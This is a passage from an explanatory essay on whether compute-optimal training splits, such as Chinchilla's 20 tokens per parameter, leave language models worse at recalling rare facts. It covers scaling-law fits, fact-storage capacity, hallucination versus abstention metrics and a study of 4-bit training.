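# Do compute-optimal training recipes trade away factual reliability?

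## How a training budget is divided, and what factual reliability means

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots. A developer with a fixed amount of computing to train one has to choose how large to make the model and how much text to train it on, since more of one leaves less for the other. The compute-optimal choice is the split that gives the lowest average error at predicting text. It became the standard reference point after *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model named Chinchilla and a rule of thumb of about 20 words or word-pieces of training text for every adjustable number in the model.

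Many people now use these models as a source of facts. Some facts appear in thousands of documents, while others, such as the opening year of a minor railway bridge, appear in two or three. A method that aims for the lowest average error might produce a model that has learned the bridge's opening year poorly, with little effect on the average. It might also give users a less dependable model than the same money could have bought.

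### Loss, size and data

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The error is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, and close to zero for a probability close to one.

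The aggregate loss is the average of that error over a broad sample of text. It is called validation loss if the developers held that text out of training. The average includes errors on punctuation, grammar, stock phrases and dates.

Researchers write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the compute budget, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how the three relate. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, which makes about 2N operations per token. Working back through the model to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That comes to 6N operations per token, and over the whole training run

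C ≈ 6ND.

With C fixed, a developer who doubles the model has to halve the data.

### The fitted law and the 20-to-1 rule

To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is a floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text.

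The published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fit had stopped too early because the code averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, while the original ones imply about 70, which contradicts both the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the original paper's other two estimation methods.

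Getting from the formula to the ratio takes a few lines. Substitute D = C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone, and find where its slope is zero. The condition that comes out is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

which means that at the best split, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

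With the corrected constants, G is about 0.12 and the exponent is 0.51, so the best model size and the best amount of data both grow roughly as the square root of the budget. Their ratio therefore stays nearly constant. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind had used that budget to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla used the same budget to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, Gopher's penalty is 0.05 for limited size and 0.13 for limited data. Chinchilla's two penalties are both close to 0.08, so their sum is lower than Gopher's.

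Gopher's proportions matched the advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their different result to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which overstated the loss of shorter runs, and relying mostly on much smaller models.

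The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03, but Chinchilla answered considerably more factual questions correctly. On closed-book benchmarks, where a model has to answer from its parameters without looking anything up, Chinchilla scored 35.5% on Natural Questions against Gopher's 28.2%, and 73.2% on TriviaQA against 63.6%. So in this comparison, the loss-based split also produced the model that recalled more facts. This is limited evidence against the view that the recipe is simply bad for facts. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale, and neither benchmark isolates rare facts. Two models also can't show where the best split for recall lies, and at the same compute budget it could favor a larger or a smaller model than Chinchilla.

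In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. They refitted the scaling law under three interpretations of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

*Skaling* (2026) estimates the best ratio of tokens to parameters from Farseer, a newer, large open collection of training runs, and finds that the ratio falls as the budget grows. A Chinchilla-style formula fitted to those runs gives around 380 tokens per parameter when extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, while the direct estimates give 20 to 40. The formula also assumes that text is plentiful and that the model sees it only once. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that it can't represent overfitting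 or distinguish fresh text from repeated text.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives a reason to expect the best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, to vary. It argues that both exponents are one third, which would make the best D/N the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the size coefficient. A data coefficient 26% larger would then double the best D/N. These coefficients come from one kind of loss on one body of text, so error on rare facts alone could well have different ones.

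*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule is optimal only for its intended purpose, minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget, and that it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

### How to read an IsoFLOP curve

Much of the evidence about how to split a training budget comes from IsoFLOP (equal-compute) curves. To draw one, a researcher picks a compute budget and trains models of different sizes, each on the number of tokens that uses up the budget. The horizontal axis is model size on a logarithmic scale and the vertical axis is final loss.

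The points form a U. On the left are models too small to make good use of all the text they were trained on, and on the right are models so large that the budget covered too little text. The bottom of the U marks the best size for that budget. With more compute, the U moves down and to the right. Hoffmann and colleagues drew nine of these curves, for budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and fitted a parabola to each to find its lowest point. They then drew a line through the lowest points to predict the best size for a budget nearly 200 times larger than the largest of the nine.

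*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the users of this procedure and shows that it is biased. The real curve is only roughly a parabola, and it is lopsided unless size and data have equal exponents, so the fitted minimum differs slightly from the true one. The error grows when the runs aren't centred on the minimum. In the paper's reanalysis of the curves Meta published for Llama 3, the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%.

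They estimate that this error wastes a surprisingly small 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. The bottom of the U is very flat. On the corrected Chinchilla formula at Gopher's budget, doubling the model size and halving the data raises the predicted loss by about 0.005, or a quarter of one percent, and halving the model size and doubling the data raises it by about the same amount. Loss is therefore a weak guide to the exact split. If recall of rare facts depends on the split more sharply than loss does, a developer could change the split to improve recall with little effect on average loss.

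### Recall, errors and abstention

A model asked a factual question can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or admit that it doesn't know. Sometimes the answer is partly right, which complicates the counting a little. Four measures describe the mix of these responses.

Recall is the share of tested facts that the model states correctly without looking them up; many benchmarks call it accuracy. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Abstention is declining to answer or saying one doesn't know. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which also include partly correct answers and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines it as i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct answers and a the number of abstentions.

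Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions, and no answer can be partly correct. Model A has learned more of the answers than Model B and guesses when it hasn't learned one, whereas Model B usually abstains.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 14 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 56 |
| Recall | 50% | 30% |
| Error rate | 45% | 14% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% (45 of 50) | 20% (14 of 70) |
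| Abstention rate | 5% | 56% |

When Model A answers, it is right 53% of the time (50 of 95), compared with 68% for Model B (30 of 44). Model A's hallucination rate of 90% therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten of its answers are wrong.

Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does no more harm than a blank, Model A is better. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, Model B is better, with a net score of 16 to Model A's 5. The models tie when a wrong answer does about 0.65 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer does more harm than that in medicine and probably less in a trivia game. Factual reliability, meaning how far a user can depend on a model's factual statements, therefore has to include both recall and abstention.

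Both imaginary models have real counterparts. Jackson and colleagues, at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions, giving them no tools and telling them to answer only if confident. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Their error rates were therefore about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions for GPT-5 and about 22 for Haiku.

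Scores have risen a great deal since. On *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' running page of results, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. On an earlier version of the page, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A hallucination rate does not measure how much a model knows, because a model that refused every question would score zero.

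Comparing models with equal knowledge is cleaner. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a structured database of facts, tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whose answers both matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama gave false descriptions in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, and the whole difference came from Llama abstaining more. (*KGHaluBench* calls these figures hallucination rates, but they are shares of all answers and so correspond to error rates in the table above.) It also found that some models abstained too much. GPT-oss-20B, for example, declined 56% of the questions, which limits its use.

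### Three claims in one question

The worry that compute-optimal recipes trade away factual reliability contains three claims, and each can be true or false separately.

The best split between parameters and data may differ for rare facts and for loss. A rare fact appears only a few times in the training data and can't be inferred from other facts. More data can add appearances of the fact, called exposures, and more parameters add room to store it. There is no obvious reason why these two needs should balance at the same ratio as they do for text in general. The mix of sources also matters. Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through only a fifth of the available news text, so facts in the two sources had very different chances of being learned.

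Whether labs use the loss-based split is a separate question. Even if the best split for facts were far from 20 tokens per parameter, the recipe would not explain factual errors in commercial models if their developers no longer follow it. Czech and colleagues write that developers frequently train the largest models in a family near the compute-optimal point but deliberately overtrain smaller ones, using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal.

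Lower recall isn't enough to establish the further claim that the resulting models are less reliable for users. Model B has much lower recall than Model A, but it is more trustworthy for many purposes. A lab might lose some recall through its choice of split and make up for it by teaching the model to abstain, or it might gain recall but lose the benefit because the model guesses.

There are three competing views on these claims. The first is that average loss gives rare facts too little weight, so a model learns them poorly when its training budget is split to minimize that loss. The second is that reliability depends mainly on how developers train the model to answer or abstain after pretraining (the initial text-prediction stage). The third is that rare facts should be kept outside the model, in sources it can search.

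## The case that average loss undervalues rare facts

Developers use average loss both to train a model and to choose its size and amount of training data. If rare facts have almost no weight in that average, they have little influence on either step.

### The argument, premise by premise

Average loss weights each fact by how often it appears in the training data. If a fact's answer makes up a share p of all tokens and the model's loss on it is ℓ, the fact contributes p × ℓ to the average. A fact with 1,024 equally likely answers carries 10 bits, or 6.9 nats (the natural-log unit used for loss). If it appears three times in Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, not knowing it at all adds only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats to the average loss. Reducing the loss by 0.01 nats on a grammatical pattern that affects one token in a hundred lowers the average by 0.0001 nats. A model would have to learn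 nearly seven million such facts to lower it as much.

A model has limited room for facts, and a rare fact takes up as much of it as a common one. A model that can't store every fact therefore lowers its loss most by storing the ones that come up most often.

A rare fact also appears only a few times in training. Each appearance shifts the parameters a little, and training on other text partly undoes the shift. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that the expected shift toward a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency. It adds that a model can often lower its loss on a rare fact by predicting something generic. For example, the model may treat an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant, because that is likely to be right when it has learned nothing about the individual.

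Together, these premises imply that a model trained to lower average loss learns common patterns before rare facts, so the facts it hasn't learned when the compute budget runs out are mostly rare ones.

This argument is not yet evidence against the 20-to-1 rule, because the premises hold for every split of compute between model size and training data. Only measuring which model size is best for learning facts can show whether another split would do better.

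### Training as compression

The most developed theory behind the argument treats a language model as a compressor. If a model assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, an encoder can record that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model with lower loss compresses text into fewer bits. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an idea from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and describes a body of text in two parts. The first is the model, and the second is whatever the model fails to predict, written out in full.

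A small model has room only for the regularities that save the most bits, which are the patterns of grammar that recur in every sentence. A larger model can add widely repeated facts, and then rarer ones. A fact that doesn't fit in the model has to be encoded with the data, which takes extra bits each time the fact appears. A fact that appears only twice in the whole library therefore adds few bits to the total.

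Pan and colleagues formalize this by assuming that each sentence combines an element of syntax from a fixed stock with an element of knowledge from a growing one. The more often a fact has appeared, the more likely it is to appear again. After n − 1 sentences containing K distinct facts, the next sentence repeats a particular fact already seen m times with probability (m − a)/(n − 1 + b), and introduces a new fact with probability (b + aK)/(n − 1 + b). The constant a lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value produces more rare facts. In the long run, the frequency of the k-th most common fact falls roughly as k^(−1/a).

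Their first result concerns the amount of data. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the avoidable loss per sentence after n sentences is at most on the order of

d_K/n^(1−a) + d_S/n,

where d_K and d_S measure the complexity of the knowledge and the syntax. With a = 0.5, a hundred times more text shrinks the syntax term a hundredfold but the knowledge term only tenfold. Grammar is soon finished, and most of the avoidable loss that remains is about facts.

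The second result concerns model size. If an ideal model can hold C bits, the k-th most common fact adds on the order of

min(k^(−1/a), C^(−1/a))

to the loss. Facts ranked well above a cutoff proportional to C each leave the same small residue. Facts far below it cost about as much as if the model had never met them. Doubling the capacity roughly doubles the number of facts above the cutoff, but each newly stored fact is rarer than the last and lowers the loss by less.

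Pan and colleagues tested both predictions on synthetic biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others. They divided the facts into four frequency classes. As models grew, loss fell first on the most common class, and the rarest class improved only in the larger models. Loss fell in the same order during a single training run.

The experiments, run in an artificial setting, support the ordering. The theorem about size is narrower than it may seem, because it assumes an ideal model that already has access to the true facts and only has to choose which to keep. It doesn't address how many exposures a real model needs to learn a fact.

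### A worked illustration

The fitted scaling law gives a rough estimate of how rare a fact must be before storing it stops being worthwhile. The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any real model.

Suppose there are a billion facts worth 10 bits each. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models can store 2 bits per parameter under favorable conditions. At that rate, the facts' 10 billion bits would take up 5 billion parameters, or about 7% of the 70 billion in a model of Chinchilla's size.

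Those parameters have other uses. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited model size adds A/N^α to the loss, where N is the number of parameters, A = 482 and α = 0.348. One extra parameter lowers this term by αA/N^(α+1), which is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³ for a 70-billion-parameter model. Five billion parameters therefore lower the loss by about 0.0020 nats per token.

If each fact appears k times in D tokens, and knowing it saves 6.93 nats every time, storing all billion of them lowers the average loss by 10⁹ × 6.93 × k/D. Setting the two amounts equal gives

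k = 0.0020 × D / (6.93 × 10⁹).

For D = 1.4 trillion tokens, k is about 0.4, and for 15 trillion it is about 4.4. It doesn't depend on the number of facts, as long as they occupy a small part of the model. It also doesn't depend on the size of each fact, because a longer fact takes up more room but reduces the loss in proportion.

The threshold in appearances rises with D, but a fact's expected number of appearances rises with D too. What the size of the model fixes is a threshold frequency. For 70 billion parameters it is about one appearance per 3.4 trillion tokens, however long the training run. The same calculation for two other sizes gives:

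| Parameters | Worth storing if it appears at least once per | Appearances in 1.4T tokens | Appearances in 15T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 185 billion tokens | 7.6 | 81 |
| 70 billion | 3.4 trillion tokens | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 700 billion | 77 trillion tokens | 0.02 | 0.2 |

At Chinchilla's size and data, the threshold is below one, so storing a fact that appears even once would lower average loss enough to justify the capacity it uses, provided the model could learn it from that one appearance. This suggests that a compute-optimal model misses rare facts mainly because it doesn't learn them fast enough, rather than because it runs out of capacity. Capacity is much scarcer in an 8-billion-parameter model heavily overtrained on 15 trillion tokens, where storing a fact seen 50 times wouldn't lower average loss enough to justify the space.

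The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that a fact is either fully stored or not stored at all, and that storing it saves the full 10 bits every time the fact appears. The weakest assumption is that a model stores 2 bits per parameter regardless of how many times it is exposed to each fact. The calculation also assumes that the formula's average return on extra parameters fairly measures the benefit of using them for something else, although that average already includes any facts larger models pick up. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a higher estimate discussed below, the thresholds would fall by almost half.

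Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, had worked out the same trade-off more rigorously. They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most for its weight. If the loss on web text falls with model size N as N^(−α), the threshold frequency for learning a fact falls as N^(−(α+1)), as in the illustration. On synthetic biographies mixed with web text, they predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15. A similar relation held between model size and the popularity of the facts released models could recall.

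Gu and colleagues also found that the change at the threshold is abrupt. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of its training text, but about 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training did little for models below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still recalled almost none of them. The 410-million-parameter model also recalled almost nothing after about 200 exposures to each biography.

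The illustration's formula gives thresholds of roughly 1,600 and 38 appearances for those two runs. These small models left out facts that appeared about two and five times as often as that, respectively, so the true thresholds were higher. This is a rough check because the formula's constants come from different text, but it suggests that the illustration overestimates how well a model learns rare facts.

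In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When they removed three quarters of the biographies but kept the set's share of the training text constant, accuracy rose to 23.5%. Each remaining person now appeared four times as often, enough to cross the threshold. Lack of space alone could not explain the failure on the full set, because the same model had room for the facts it later learned. Storing them had been an inefficient way to lower the loss when each person appeared less often.

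### How many exposures a fact takes

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from experiments designed to measure storage directly. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with random attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the attributes were random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained, which was about 48 bits per person, excluding the name. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies, then used each model's errors on names and attributes to calculate how many bits it had stored. They avoided averaging the loss over every word because most words in a biography carry no knowledge.

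When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models at every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The researchers estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

Real training text is much less favorable for storing facts. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training tokens with junk biographies, each appearing too rarely to be worth learning. The model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when those facts were seen 100 times, by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Adding a marker, much like a website's name, to the start of the useful text shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold, because the model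 learned to prioritize marked text. So even at a fixed size, how much a model stores depends heavily on how often it sees a fact and on the text around it.

Estimates of peak capacity have stayed in the same range since then. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) estimates about 2.2 bits per parameter, counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates about 3.6, using a measure that covers memorized data in general. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. That is about 200 times the 5 billion parameters in the illustration, though the two figures are for different collections of facts.

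The best-known evidence from natural text comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), in which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those would be documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

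Human accuracy, measured on people who could read the background text, was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. As a direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already failed most of them.

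Counting documents overstates how often a model sees a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents might therefore mean three or four real exposures, and 25% accuracy is fairly good for so few. Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses from context.

The paper's most quoted result is an extrapolation. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead. This thousandfold difference shows how imprecise the extrapolation is, since a slight change in the line's slope changes the estimated size by orders of magnitude.

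Later models have overtaken that forecast. Storing 10¹⁸ parameters at one byte each would take a million terabytes, far more than any released model needs. Yet Claude Fable 5.1, without looking anything up, correctly answers 68% of Artificial Analysis' set of difficult questions, a different test from Natural Questions. The BLOOM line described one family of models trained with one recipe. Even in 2022, Chinchilla beat Gopher on Natural Questions with a quarter of the parameters, because it was trained on more data. Kandpal and colleagues suggested that repeating the data more often might also help. The paper's finding that accuracy depends on how often a model sees a fact in training still holds, but its claim that only absurdly large models could overcome this does not.

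Frequency alone doesn't explain which facts a model knows. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training with a more precise count of mentions. Between stages of training, the model was still learning facts that had only 1 to 10 mentions and forgetting some that had more than 1,000. Learning may also depend on when a fact appears during training and how the text refers to its subject.

Model size also affects how much a model retains from a single exposure. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of common and rare tasks. They withheld a rare task for long stretches, 1,280 training steps in one experiment, before showing it again. Narrow networks learned a little of the task at each showing but lost it while training on the common ones, whereas wide networks kept most of it and built on it at the next showing.

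They argue that once a network has mastered the common tasks, those tasks produce only weak adjustments, which no longer overwrite what it has learned about the rare one. A wide network reaches that point, but a narrow one may never. The same pattern appeared when they inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex ones. Because these tasks were skills rather than isolated facts, the result applies to facts only by analogy.

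If it does carry over, it makes the best split between model size and data harder to predict. A shortage of exposures could be a reason to train a smaller model on more data. But if larger models retain more from each exposure, the same shortage could equally be a reason to train a larger model on less text, so the frequency of facts isn't enough to choose between them.

### A cost that loss hides: training in 4-bit arithmetic

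The most detailed demonstration that average loss can hide slow learning of rare facts comes from work on arithmetic precision, which developers also choose by watching the loss. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Chips can do this faster if each number takes fewer bits, but this introduces rounding errors. A common format, BF16, uses 16 bits per number. NVIDIA's NVFP4, one of several 4-bit floating-point (FP4) formats, uses 4 bits plus shared scaling factors. Published FP4 recipes reach nearly the same loss as higher-precision training.

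Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, asked whether models with similar loss learn rare facts similarly well. They wrote biographies of imaginary people with six attributes each and divided the people evenly into nine groups. People in the first group appeared once during training, and the number of appearances doubled with each group, up to 256. In one set of runs, the models trained only on biographies. In the other, biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens of web text. They paired each 4-bit model with a 16-bit model that had the same architecture and was trained on the same text in the same order.

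Lu and Zhang plotted recall against the number of exposures for each model. The 4-bit curve lies to the right of the 16-bit curve because the 4-bit model needs more exposures to reach the same recall. They measured the horizontal distance between the curves at recall levels from 20% to 80% and averaged it on a logarithmic scale. They call the resulting factor the exposure multiplier.

| | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
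|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposure multiplier, same training tokens | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Same tokens, both models tested in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Exposure multiplier, same validation loss | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Same loss, both models tested in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.21 | 1.11 |

A half-percent difference in loss thus came with a need for about a third more exposures. The direction was the same in all six repetitions of each main comparison. The third row separates learning from testing, since a model could have learned a fact and still reproduce it incorrectly when tested in 4-bit arithmetic. The gap is smaller in that row, and it shrinks more in web text, but most of it remains on biographies alone.

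The comparisons at equal loss are the most relevant to the argument but the least certain. Lu and Zhang compare the finished 4-bit model with an earlier checkpoint of its 16-bit counterpart that had the same validation loss. The multiplier is about 1.2, but for web text with 16-bit testing it drops to 1.11, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.26, so there may be no penalty in that case. The 16-bit checkpoint had also seen 5 to 6% less text and hadn't finished the final phase of training. These disadvantages bias the multiplier toward 1.

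#### Why the loss barely moves

One of their propositions makes the frequency argument exact. Let x be the logarithm (base 2) of a fact's number of exposures and ℓ(x) the average loss on such facts in the 16-bit model. Suppose low precision delays learning by a constant δ on that scale, so that the 4-bit loss is ℓ(x − δ). If a share q(x) of the facts have x, the increase in average loss on the facts is

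ΔL = Σ q(x) 2ˣ [ℓ(x − δ) − ℓ(x)] / Σ q(x) 2ˣ.

The factor 2ˣ is the number of exposures. It appears because validation text contains each fact as often as training text does. With nine equal groups, the people seen 256 times account for half of all the fact tokens, and the top two groups account for three quarters. Both models already predict the facts about those people accurately, so the bracketed term is nearly zero for them. A delay that affects every fact equally therefore shows up almost entirely in the groups with fewer exposures, which have little weight in the average.

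The measurements support this argument. On biographies alone, 4-bit training added between 0.67 and 0.85 nats to the loss on facts with one to four exposures, but no more than 0.07 once a fact had 32 exposures. The average increase is 0.32 nats if every fact counts equally, but 0.04 if facts are weighted by frequency. Including the fixed wording that all biographies share reduces the increase further, to the 0.5% in the table. In the web-text runs, the validation text contained none of the biographies, as would often happen with rare facts in practice, so validation loss could not directly measure whether the model knew the facts in them.

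#### Where the delay comes from

Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which is the direction and strength of the adjustment that would lower the loss. Lu and Zhang rounded only the gradient calculation to 4 bits and kept the predictions in 16 bits. Validation loss rose by just 0.1%, but the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures. When they instead added random noise of the same size and pattern to the 16-bit gradients, it needed 1.11 times as many. This noise averages out to zero, so it doesn't consistently push the model in any wrong direction.

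Noise in the gradients slows learning under Adam, the standard algorithm that turns gradients into parameter adjustments. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that large gradients don't produce huge steps. Noise increases the average square, which shrinks every step. If the noise has r times the average squared size of the gradient, each exposure moves the parameter only 1/√(1 + r) as far, and noise as large as the gradient would raise the number of exposures needed by about 41%. Noise also enters the step itself, displacing useful signal.

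To separate the effects, Lu and Zhang added noise at twice the 4-bit level to one running average or to both. Noise in the average square alone worsened the result by a factor of 1.10, but this effect faded as training went on, as the effect of a slightly low learning rate does. Noise in both averages worsened the result by a factor of 1.33. About two thirds of that increase, on the logarithmic scale, came from the loss of signal, and this part persisted to the end of training.

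Lu and Zhang raised the learning rate of the 4-bit runs just enough to restore the expected step. The multiplier stayed at 0.99 of its original value, when it should have fallen to 0.76 if shrunken steps were the whole cause. They caution that full 4-bit training also introduces errors that don't average out, so the two-thirds share may not apply to it.

Developers who tune a recipe by its loss can also misjudge how much they have repaired. Lu and Zhang adapted NVIDIA's published recipe, which keeps some layers at higher precision, among other changes. Their version closed 60% of the gap in loss but removed only 42% of the extra exposures. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not help with rare facts seen before the switch. Even rare facts that first appeared afterwards kept about half of their deficit, so the earlier 4-bit training had made the model slower to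 learn new facts.

#### How far the result reaches

The models had between 12 million and 100 million parameters and were trained on at most a billion tokens. Lu and Zhang also emulated the 4-bit arithmetic on an ordinary graphics card, which reproduces the rounding but not the speed of real 4-bit hardware. If that hardware processes text more than 1.5 times as fast, and the same facts appear more often in the additional text, a lab could get a model to learn more rare facts by training in 4 bits. Lu and Zhang didn't measure this. It is also unknown whether the multiplier grows or shrinks at commercial scale.

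The study is evidence about compute-optimal training by analogy, since it varied precision and didn't change the split between model size and data. It shows that two training runs can have almost the same loss and still differ by a third in how efficiently they learn facts. The argument depends on such a gap being possible, but the study doesn't show that moving away from 20 tokens per parameter produces one.

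In the study, the models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer in web text, and their recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. In the worked illustration, the break-even points for a 70-billion-parameter model were 0.4 and 4.4 appearances. Larger models may need fewer exposures than the small ones in the study, but the gap leaves a wide range of facts that would be worth storing yet appear too seldom for a model to learn.

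### Whether frequency is a fair guide to what users need

An obvious objection is that rare facts should have little weight in the average loss. People write about what interests them, so a fact that hardly anyone writes down is probably one that hardly anyone will ask about. Model capacity and training time used to learn the opening year of a minor railway bridge can't be used for grammar, programming or the capital of Kenya. On this view, weighting facts by how often they appear in the training text reflects demand fairly accurately, without a separate survey.

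Some research supports the idea that what people look up roughly tracks what people write about. Kandpal and colleagues found that the quiz questions in TriviaQA are mostly about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. When Gu and colleagues couldn't count how often a fact appeared in the training data of released models, they used visits to the relevant Wikipedia page as a substitute. This works only if page visits roughly track how often people write about the fact.

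The correlation is weaker where the stakes are high. As an example, Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant symptoms, though diagnosis takes reasoning as well as recall. Their legal examples are closer to pure recall. Models that do well on standardized bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Few web pages discuss a county's filing deadline, but someone who asks about it probably has a case there.

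People also probably ask models about rarer facts than those in typical training text, because they don't need to ask about what everyone knows. They are more likely to ask about something they couldn't recall or find easily, and such facts are on average less widely written about. Measuring the size of this effect would take a large sample of real queries matched to counts of the relevant training text.

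Even if the training text mentioned facts in the same proportions as users asked about them, average loss would reflect only how often each fact comes up. It gives a mention of a drug interaction no more weight than a mention of a film's release date, although a wrong answer about the drug interaction can do far more harm. A developer who cared about that harm would want to weight each fact by its frequency multiplied by the harm an error would cause. The two weightings may differ little for a general chatbot used mostly for drafting and programming, but they differ a great deal for a medical or legal assistant. The compute-optimal recipe accounts only for frequency.

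## The case that reliability is decided after pretraining

People who hold the second view can accept the whole argument about rare facts. They argue that no affordable recipe would store every fact, so users will always ask some questions a model can't answer. It matters to users whether the model detects those questions and responds with "I don't know", and developers shape that behavior mostly in post-training.

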